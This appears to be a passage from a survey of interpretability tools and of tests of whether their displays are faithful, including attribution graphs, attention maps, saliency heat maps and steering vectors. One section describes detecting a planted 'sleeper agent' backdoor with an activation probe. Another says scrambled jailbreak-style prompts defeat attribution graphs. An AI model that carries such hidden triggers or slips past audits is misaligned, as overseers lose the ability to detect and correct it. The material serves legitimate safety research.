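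A description can also contain invented details, known as confabulations. Gurnee and colleagues attribute part of this risk to training the verbalizer and reconstructor together. Suppose an activation represents a legal dispute and contains nothing about Boston, but the verbalizer writes "a dispute in a Boston court". If the verbalizer often adds "Boston" when describing activations of this type, the reconstructor can learn to treat the word as a clue to them. The false detail then improves the score, and a reader can't tell that it serves as a signal between the two models.

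A good reconstruction can also hide a serious mistake. If the activation is (10, 1) and the reconstruction is (10, 0), the reconstruction recovers 99 per cent of the squared length but misses the second number completely. The J-space results suggest that this could matter in practice. In one experiment on what models can report, the J-space held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in a concept's representation but had most of the influence on the answer. A description could get the rest right and still be wrong about what drives the answer. A reconstruction score therefore doesn't support the strong claim by Neuronpedia (2026), which hosts a public demonstration of the method, that the method lets people read a model's "internal thoughts in plain English".

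Prose is still the strongest alternative to a picture, because it can express the relations between concepts that gauges and lists leave out. However, an invented sentence can read as fluently as a true one. The Jacobian lens always gives the same list for the same activation, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the calculation. But to check a description from an autoencoder, a reader would have to understand the verbalizer that wrote it, whose own activations are just as hard to read.

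Gurnee and colleagues tried a compromise called the oracle lens, which writes short phrases. They fixed the reconstructor before training the phrase-writing model with it, so the two couldn't develop a shared code. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller, one phrase was "this dosage be toxic". This links the danger to the dose, which a list of words can't do. The researchers expect this design to confabulate less but haven't shown that it does. The oracle lens accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in the activations, much less than an autoencoder does.

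The choice also depends on how much a user wants to see at once. The ten tokens of the Colosseum prompt pass through 80 layers in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which makes 800 activations. At 50 words each, a full set of descriptions would total 40,000 words, whereas a grid can show a word for each activation on a few screens. A tool could use the grid to find an interesting cell, describe only that cell, and then let the user change the activation to test the description.

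## Attribution displays: which parts led to which output

Attribution displays estimate where the information in a grid cell came from and whether the answer depended on it, which the word in the cell doesn't show. The simplest is a heat map over the prompt that shades tokens darker the more they contributed to the output. For the Colosseum prompt, the pieces of "Colosseum" would probably be dark and the opening "The" pale.

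### Heat maps over the prompt

The shade usually comes from a gradient, which measures how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. The software calculates how fast the model's score for the output token, such as "Rome", changes with each number in each input token's starting list of numbers. One extra pass, backwards through the network, covers the whole prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B this gives 4,096 rates per token, which must be reduced to a single number to set the token's shade in a heat map.

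*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) distinguishes sensitivity from saliency. Sensitivity measures how strongly the output would react to a change in the token, and is the length of the list of rates, treated as a vector. Saliency measures what the token contributes as it stands. One way to compute it is to multiply each rate by the matching number in the token's own list and add the products. For example, if a token's numbers are (2, 1) and the rates are (0.5, −1), the sensitivity is √(0.25 + 1), or about 1.1, but the saliency is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. A heat map of sensitivity would colour this token and a heat map of saliency would leave it blank, so a display needs to be labelled with the quantity it shows.

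Both scores depend on the slope at a single point, which can be misleading. Suppose an output rises in step with an input until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. If the input is 3, the slope is zero, and so is the saliency, although setting the input to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slope along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the distance of 3 gives 1, which matches the drop in output. A baseline of 2 would give 0, so the choice of baseline matters.

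Occlusion is easier to explain to a user. It blanks out one token, runs the model again and records how far the score for "Rome" falls. Testing every token in the ten-token Colosseum prompt takes eleven runs, including one with nothing blanked out. But a sentence with a blanked-out token is unlike most of the training data, so part of the fall may come from the unusual input.

*Ecco* (Alammar, 2021) is an early interactive library for exploring generated text that includes gradient scores. Such displays take little compute and work on almost any model, but Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. A heat map also can't show how tokens combine. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "capital" and "Dallas" may both be dark, but the colours don't show whether the model identified the state as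 Texas.

### How an attention map differs

An attention map looks similar to an attribution display but shows the weights that an attention head uses to blend information from different positions. *BertViz* draws these weights in one view for the heads in a single layer and another for every head in every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, the second view would contain 1,024 maps of the same prompt.

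A saliency heat map covers the whole route from the input to one output, while an attention weight covers only one step along it. By a middle layer, the activation at "um" can hold the whole name of the building, so a strong weight on "um" doesn't mean that those two letters mattered. The weight also doesn't reflect the size of the value it multiplies. If a head gives two positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but the values there have sizes of 0.1 and 5, the contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so the position with the fainter line contributes more.

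Attention maps also aren't specific to one answer. The weights are the same whether the user wants to know why the model favoured "Rome" or why it gave "Paris" some probability, whereas a gradient score can be computed separately for each word. Bastings and Filippova conclude that developers who want to know which input tokens mattered should use saliency methods, though they still consider the role of attention worth studying for its own sake.

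Later tools showed more than the attention weights in a single prompt. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots queries and keys from many inputs in one shared space, so that the shape of the plot shows how a head tends to attend. In image models, these plots showed heads that group patches by hue and brightness. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) traces a prediction back through the layers to individual attention heads and neurons. An attribution graph does the same kind of tracing with features that people can label.

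### How to build an attribution graph

Anthropic introduced its version of attribution graphs in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The first step is to replace the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are easier to interpret. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few features. It therefore approximates the MLP's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs an activation without showing how the model computed it.

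Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For the third layer, the calculation is

a₃ = f(E₃ x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃ a₁ + D₂₃ a₂ + D₃₃ a₃

x₃ is the activation entering the MLP. E₃ is a table of weights that turns x₃ into a list of feature strengths, a₃, and the function f sets any strength below a threshold to zero. The D tables turn the strengths from layers 1, 2 and 3 into ŷ₃, the predicted MLP output. Training reduces the prediction error while keeping few features active. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

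Replacing the MLPs with these predictions gives a replacement model, which only roughly copies the original. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement's top-ranked next token matched the original's about half the time. The test was harder than predicting ordinary text because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Errors also accumulate, because each layer works on the slightly wrong output of the layers below.

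To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the copy. They add the missing part of each MLP's output back in as an error node, and they keep the attention weights and the numbers used to rescale activations from the original run. The corrected copy then reproduces every activation and the final output exactly. These corrections guarantee the match even for a poor transcoder, in which case the error nodes supply more of each MLP's output.

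Holding attention fixed makes the remaining influences simple enough to add up. The value of an arrow from a source feature s to a target feature t is

arrow = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the strength of the source and w_st is its effective weight on the target. The weight adds up every direct route between the two features, through the residual stream or through the fixed attention, that doesn't pass through another feature. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes the word "Austin". Its arrow is 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 3 and an error node contributes −0.5, the total is 4.5. The target feature is active if 4.5 exceeds its threshold.

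A complete graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so the software prunes it, keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. To calculate a node's influence, it ignores the signs of the arrows' weights and rescales the weights entering each node so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies the weights along each path from the node to the output and adds up the results. If the output gets half its input directly from "Texas" and half from "say Austin", and "say Austin" gets 60 per cent of its input from "Texas", the total influence of "Texas" is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

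Ameisen and colleagues use a prompt about an acronym to show how much is lost when a graph is pruned. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that the graph still explains. A score of 1 would mean that nothing is missing.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

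A reader can take in a 27-node graph at once, but by this measure it omits more than 40% of the explanation.

The final step is to group similar features by hand into what the papers call supernodes. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so one box can represent all three. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered everything they needed. The diagrams in the papers therefore reflect human judgements about which features belong together, as well as the software's measurements.

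Labels also depend on judgement. In simple arithmetic, the team could check each feature on every two-digit addition problem, and they found that they had often mislabelled features when they relied only on sample texts. For example, they thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. For vaguer concepts such as refusal, there is no complete list of cases that would reveal such errors.

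### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered "Austin" to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It could have worked out the state first or learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" promote features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" promote a group labelled "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin", which raises the score of the answer. Arrows also run straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" features, so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

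These findings describe the corrected copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested them on Haiku itself. They labelled and grouped the features first, then set each group to a negative multiple of its original strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with words that weren't capitals.

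The effects on other features are weaker evidence than they look, because the experiment holds the MLP outputs at chosen values over a range of layers. Within that range, changing one feature automatically has the effect its arrow predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, which are not guaranteed to match the predictions.

In their most convincing test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", so the capital it named depended on a step it never wrote down, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant". The researchers used the graph to identify which features to swap and where.

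The swap shows that the model can use the Texas step, but not how much that step contributed in the original run compared with the shortcut. Some of the other swaps had to be applied more strongly, particularly where the replacement wasn't a US state. A swap strong enough to produce the expected answer may take the model's internal activity outside the range that occurs in normal use.

For the addition problem 36 + 59, the attribution graph has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit while keeping the approximate size. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly separated the two kinds of calculation but was not accurate enough to predict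 every result.

Researchers can also find things in a graph that they weren't looking for. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The graph traced the final rhyme back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme at the last moment. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the plan.

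### What the arrows leave out

The published examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even these graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The estimate is informal and covers prompts that specialists chose, so it may not apply to everyday questions. Still, it suggests that a graph of a random reply would often explain little.

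Error nodes limit what an attribution graph can explain. Arrows leave them but none enter, so a path that reaches one can't be traced any further. This often matters little for ordinary prompts, because features carry enough of the computation. But when Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with oddly mixed capitals and scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse. The transcoder had presumably seen little text like this in training. Attempts to get past a model's safeguards often look unusual, so a graph may fail on the prompts an auditor most wants to understand.

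Fixed attention causes a different failure. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph correctly shows arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. But this explains little, because the graph takes the positions each head attends to as given. It omits the more interesting fact that a head attended to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matched the current word.

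The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The model chose B, 1945. The graph traces the answer to the letter B among the options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. Because every arrow may be accurate, a reader could easily mistake the graph for an account of how the model answered the question.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They seem to be active by default, but a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. To explain why the model confidently gives a wrong answer, a researcher may need to know why these features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

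A graph can look simple because of the tool used to make it. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduces them all to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the model contains that loop, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model reaches the answer.

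Reading a graph also takes skill. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture in one to two hours, but testing takes more time. They found the raw graphs of little use without a good interactive interface. They also caution that an audit with these methods that found nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

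### Circuit Tracer and Neuronpedia

For the first two months, outsiders could look at the published graphs, but the software that made them had not been released. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) then announced Circuit Tracer, a free library for producing graphs of popular open models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed it with Decode Research. Users can view the graphs in a browser on Neuronpedia, the website whose feature labels appear in ConceptViz.

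According to its package page, the *circuit-tracer* library computes the arrows between input tokens, features, error nodes and possible outputs. It displays the result in the interface from the original papers, where users can label and group nodes. Users can also set any feature to a chosen strength and run the model again. They could therefore build a graph of the Dallas prompt on an open model, look for a Texas feature and test whether the answer depends on it.

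The software needs a transcoder for the model, and training one takes a lot of computing time. Barez and colleagues cite an estimate of 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, to train a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-9B. The size of a cross-layer transcoder grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, because each layer needs a separate table of weights for every later layer it writes to. With 32,768 features at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, their formula gives about 75 billion weights, over nine times as many as the model itself. A separate transcoder for each layer is much smaller, and Circuit Tracer accepts those too. Barez and colleagues found only a few studies that had applied cross-layer transcoders, and they attribute this to the difficulty of training and using them.

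Interpreting the graph is slow even when someone else has already trained the transcoder. In *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an outside user of Neuronpedia's graphs describes first printing out the activations and annotating them by hand over several days. The user then gave the model related prompts that present the same concepts in different contexts, and compared which features responded to each. In the Dallas graph, a feature that responds to every mention of Texas should probably be labelled "Texas", while one that responds only to Texan law would need a narrower label. This approach could make labelling faster, but the choice of prompts still determines which differences show up.

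More recent work may reduce the need for transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues noted that the method also works with a model's own neurons as nodes, although transcoders did better on all their measures. Arora and colleagues' 2026 result on subject-verb agreement suggests that neuron graphs could stay small, at least for simple grammar. An MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so a graph of every neuron would need no error nodes. Pruning would still remove part of the explanation, and it isn't clear that neurons would work as well for a prompt like the one about Dallas.

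Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained attention weights as interactions between features and added them to attribution graphs. A matching score comes from multiplying a query by a key, so if each is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of one query feature and one key feature. A hundred features in each make 10,000 pairs, so a display again has to show only the largest. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a large pair would probably combine "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt".

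### HeadVis and the behaviour of a single head

A pair of features explains why a head attended to one position in one text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for finding out what a head does in general, and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5. A user starts with a scatter plot of all the heads, arranged by measures such as how often a head copies repeated text. Choosing a head brings up the passages where it is most active, and hovering over a token shows where the head attends from that token. The user can then see which features led the head to attend there and what information it copied.

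One head behaves as in the "Aunt Sally" case but with a looser match. Induction heads continue a repeated pattern by finding an earlier match and copying what followed. In a poem, this head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copied the line break, although "gleam" hadn't appeared before. The feature pairs showed that it was matching the sound of the two words. A map of attention weights would have shown the link between the two positions but not the reason for it.

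Another head was already known from research on how the model keeps track of line width. Luger and colleagues found that it does three apparently unrelated things:

- it looks from one line break to a previous one, the behaviour already described;
- it connects the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability";
- it connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

To check whether the three behaviours were really different, they plotted the head's internal activations using principal component analysis, which reduces data to the directions in which it varies most. The behaviours formed separate clusters. This supports the distinction but doesn't prove it, because the head might respond to something the plot doesn't show. They also tried other years in a fixed sentence, and the head attended strongly to earlier text only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the sample passages nor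 the feature pairs had suggested this limit.

Earlier work had identified a third head as the one that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most strongly contained such a question. The head also helped the model label the sentiment of a text and write dialogue between two speakers. It seemed to find and copy whatever the model had marked as relevant. Its plot showed a single cloud without clusters. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one general function, but they examined only a handful of examples and can't yet describe that function precisely enough to test it.

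The last head was tested on sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country, when one of them is actually elsewhere. In 98 per cent of 185 such sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. Random choice would pick the foreign city about 20 per cent of the time. On this evidence alone, someone making a display might label the head "finds the odd one out".

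In ordinary text, the pattern was much less clear. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word, "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". A reader who saw only the tokens and the attention weight could not have known this.

Luger and colleagues tested the connection by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other places. The weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with its capital, "Lusaka". Across the 51 other African countries they tried, the median was 0.27. This fits the idea that the head attends less when the two places belong together. But the median is much closer to the weight for Zambia than to the weight for Ivory Coast, so something else must also have raised the original weight.

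Luger and colleagues conclude from these cases and earlier research that a head's behaviour across all kinds of text rarely matches what one narrow task suggests. "Rarely" isn't a measured rate, since they studied four heads in detail and chose them because they were informative. The examples still show why labelling a head after a single experiment is risky. A display that labelled the second head "line width" would be wrong whenever that head was joining the parts of a word, and "multiple choice" would be too narrow a label for the third.

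The tool also examines one link between two tokens at a time. An attention head might attend to a word only because the text contains no better match, and a view of a single link wouldn't show how the other words compared.

Anthropic has published the interface's code as *headvis*, but it doesn't maintain the code, and users have to supply the software that runs their model. The released version doesn't let users type in a new sentence or rank all heads by how strongly they link two chosen tokens. The study of the fourth head relied on both features, so anyone repeating it with the released code would have to add them. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced that Neuronpedia had made more than 36,000 heads from 37 models available to browse.

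## Technical tests of whether a display matches the computation

A display is faithful if it matches what the model computes. Nobody can judge this by how plausible the picture looks, because nobody knows in advance what the correct picture would be. Researchers therefore test displays indirectly. They randomise the model's weights to see if the picture changes, use the display to predict the model's behaviour on new prompts, change the displayed quantity to see if the output changes accordingly, and compare the display with a simpler baseline. Barez and colleagues find that interpretability studies often report carefully chosen examples and leave out failures and baselines, so the paper that introduces a display seldom provides enough evidence that it is faithful.

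### Randomising the weights

A display that looks the same for a trained network as for one with random weights can't be showing what the trained network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to heat maps meant to highlight the parts of a photograph that mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and redrew the map after each step.

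Maps of plain gradients changed when layers were randomized, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, stayed almost the same however many layers were random. They looked similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. People understandably trusted such maps, since they would expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline.

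Integrated gradients, and gradients multiplied by the input, gave a less clear result. The bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the scores soon bore no relation to the original ones. Multiplying by the input keeps the bird visible. If three pixels have the values 0, 0 and 5, gradients of 2, −3 and 1 give scores of 0, 0 and 5, and gradients of −1, 4 and −2 give 0, 0 and −10. The third pixel stands out both times, so a map that colours pixels only by the size of the score hardly changes.

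Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. If a heat map of a CT scan looks the same when the network has been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit in this test.

A map that passes these tests depends on the weights or the labels, but it may still be wrong. The outcome also depends on the images used. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to randomised weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the answer, and found that Guided Backpropagation, which does modify them, also passed. When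 an image contains a single object, a good map and a bad one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to the sparse autoencoders behind concept maps. They trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A separate language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a label, the researchers marked tokens in sample passages and asked the labelling model to judge, from the label alone, whether those tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

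In the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced every token's starting list with fresh noise. Random layers scramble a token's starting list in much the same way every time, so "river" can still leave a recognisable pattern. An autoencoder can find that pattern, and the label "the word 'river'" will be correct. Heap and colleagues suspect that something like this explains their result, but they haven't confirmed it.

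One difference was that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random copies stayed tied to one or a few. So a concept map with accurate labels may show little more than which words are in the text. A feature that responds to rivers, canals and lakes is better evidence than a single-word feature that the model has learned something.

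In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary and left the language model unchanged. In one version, they fixed each feature's direction at random and trained the rest of the autoencoder. In a softer version, the directions could change during training, but their similarity to the random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or more. The softer version's labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary, and it did at least as well as that dictionary on a test of editing facts.

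The softer version is only partly random, though, because a similarity of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees. At that angle, the part added by training is 0.6 times as long as the whole direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). With completely fixed directions, the share of variation that one type of autoencoder could reconstruct fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Even then, at one setting, the best single feature identified concepts such as sentiment or programming language as accurately as in a trained dictionary. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few will fit a concept by chance.

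Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested reconstructed about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. If real models' activations are similar, a concept map could omit most rare concepts and still have a good reconstruction score.

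Training the dictionary helps with some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared a trained dictionary with a random one of the same size. On biomedical matching tasks, the trained dictionary scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher, on a scale where 1 means the correct match always ranks first.

A faithful display should also stay the same if the model has not changed. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) trained several dictionaries on the same model, changing only the random seed. Fewer than 4 per cent of the features in one dictionary had a close one-to-one match in another, though broad statistics about the features were stable. Individual points on a concept map may therefore depend on chance, as the comparison of transcoder dictionaries also suggested.

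For the probes behind some gauges, researchers randomise the labels instead. Barez and colleagues describe a control task in which the same kind of probe is trained on randomly assigned labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 96 per cent on real labels and 60 per cent on random ones has a selectivity of 36 points. If it scores 94 per cent on random labels, it can learn almost any labelling, so its 96 per cent on the real ones is weak evidence about the model.

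### Predicting behaviour on new prompts

A gauge can serve as a warning if its reading predicts what the model will do on prompts not used to build the gauge. The validation of the sunburst's trait scores didn't test this, and the assistant scale predicted harmful answers only moderately well.

Barez and colleagues describe a much stronger result from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. To detect the hidden behaviour, another team used pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" They subtracted the average activation for one answer from the average for the other, which gave them a direction along which to measure activations on other prompts. Although the examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour,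 a prompt with the trigger scored higher than one without it in over 99 per cent of comparisons.

This would make an excellent alarm for that model, but it doesn't show that the direction means "danger". The team's explanation is that the two groups of activations were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. They had also planted the behaviour, and one that develops during ordinary training might not stand out so clearly.

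A probe can make good predictions from information that the model never uses. Suppose one number in an activation records whether a request is dangerous, and later layers use it to determine whether the model refuses. Another number records whether the text mentions a weapon, and no later layer uses it. Most dangerous requests in the test set mention weapons, so a probe that reads the second number predicts refusals well. But when someone asks about a sword in a museum, the probe predicts a refusal and the model answers.

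Information that an early layer computed can remain in the residual stream after the model has finished using it. A probe meant to detect danger may also be detecting weapons instead, if the two occur together in the test prompts. More prompts of the same kind won't expose this problem, so the test needs prompts with only one of the two properties, such as a dangerous request that doesn't involve a weapon. A low score doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be present in a form that a simple probe can't read.

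Barez and colleagues consider detection enough for an alarm, because an alarm only has to flag a problem, not explain it. A panel that claims to show why a chatbot gave its answer has to meet a higher standard.

Word lists and attention-head labels have similar problems on new prompts. Two examples are the language names in the Jacobian lens and the head that picked out foreign cities.

### Changing the displayed quantity

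To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it. Activation patching replaces a whole activation, which can change many things at once. Amnesic probing removes only the part that lies along a probe's direction, w:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

The earlier activation (3, 1) had a measurement of 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose measurement is zero. If the model then does worse at a task, the removed part was contributing to it. If its performance doesn't change, the result is as inconclusive as a patch that leaves the answer unchanged.

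*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested sparse autoencoder features by removing them. It linked each feature to the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and chose the 150 features with the strongest links at each of four layers in two small Pythia models. It then removed each chosen feature's contribution while the model processed new text. A feature passed if its removal worsened the model's predictions of the linked token clearly more than its predictions of other tokens.

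About 45 per cent of the features passed, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features that were active about as often. The links are therefore informative, but more than half of the strong links still failed the test. The pass rate ranged from 24 to 58 per cent across layers. Some features may have failed wrongly, because the effect of removing one feature can be too small to detect or other features can compensate for it.

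The removal also has to be specific to the target behaviour. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as the target's share of the total effect across a set of behaviours. If removing an "empathy" feature lowers a model's empathy score by 6 points and its grammar and arithmetic scores by 2 each, the specificity is 6 / (6 + 2 + 2), or 0.6. Removing random parts of the same size gives a baseline.

Success in an editing test doesn't prove that each displayed feature has the meaning on its label. In the test that Korznikov and colleagues used, software learns which features to swap so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. A trained dictionary scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and one with random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. The software can produce a useful edit by combining many features that mean little individually.

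Attribution graphs need the same kind of test, because error nodes make the corrected copy match the model whether or not the graph is right. Replacing Texas features with California ones had the effect the graph implied, but one prediction from the addition graph was slightly off.

### How well steering directions generalise

A gauge with a slider also implies that moving the slider will have the same kind of effect in any conversation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) summarises tests by Tan and colleagues that cast doubt on this. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat along directions for many behaviours. The effect varied greatly between inputs, and on a substantial share of them it was the opposite of what was intended. This was partly because the models favoured certain answers, such as "A" over "B", even though the training examples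 were balanced.

The directions also had weaker effects when new instructions in the prompt supported or opposed the behaviour. They worked best when the model already tended to behave as desired. So a slider that works on average could push a particular reply the wrong way, and it may be weakest when the user most needs it.

More recent results are better for directions meant to make a model acknowledge a cue from the prompt in its chain of thought. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that directions built from any of its datasets were effective on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, including some that had no effect on the data used to build them. The size of the effect depended mainly on the test setting, so a direction's success or failure in one setting doesn't show whether it will work in others.

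Steering can also damage the reply. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), stronger steering produced more of the intended behaviour but also tended to produce more degraded text. The damage depended heavily on the examples used to find the direction, and for some directions there was almost none. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts to measure changes in language quality, general ability and safety. Without such a comparison, a user who turns up "honesty" and gets a blunter answer can't tell whether the answer is also less accurate.

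Barez and colleagues point out that even when steering has a clean effect, it may change several features at once or work through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers argued about a similar test in 2019, when attention maps were a popular way to explain text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace replaced a classifier's attention weights with very different ones and found that the prediction often barely changed. The original weights also agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. They concluded that an attention map shouldn't count as an explanation of the prediction.

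Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its attention weights together with its other weights. Jain and Wallace had made up new attention weights for one prediction at a time and left everything else fixed, so a trained model wouldn't necessarily produce their alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

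A small example shows how both sides could be partly right. Suppose an attention head gives two positions weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If both positions hold the value 2, the result is 2, and swapping the weights changes nothing. The attention map correctly shows where the head got its information, but the choice of position made no difference. If the values are 2 and 8, the result is 2.6, and swapping the weights raises it to 7.4. The map looks the same in both cases because it leaves out the values.

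Barez and colleagues still warn that attention weights are only weakly linked to causal importance, and they extend the warning to gradient methods. They argue that no attribution method can establish by itself what information a model uses, so researchers need to confirm its results by intervening on the model. An attention map remains useful for deciding where to intervene.

### Comparing a display with the text and simpler tools

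A reading can be accurate and still be unnecessary if people could learn the same thing more easily. For example, the classifier that used only sequences of words and letters matched TalkTuner's probes. Word lists can be unnecessary in the same way. The Jacobian lens showed "spider" for the prompt about the animal that spins webs, but anyone who reads that prompt also thinks of a spider. Showing that the lens is useful would require prompts where a careful reader guesses wrong and the lens is right.

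Several studies from 2025 compared features with simpler ways of reading the same activations, and Korznikov and colleagues cite them as evidence of the limits of sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes. On the AxBench benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that subtracting one average activation from another detected concepts better than features did. Someone who already knows which concept to look for may therefore do better with a gauge than with a concept map. A concept map is more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, but these comparisons didn't test that use.

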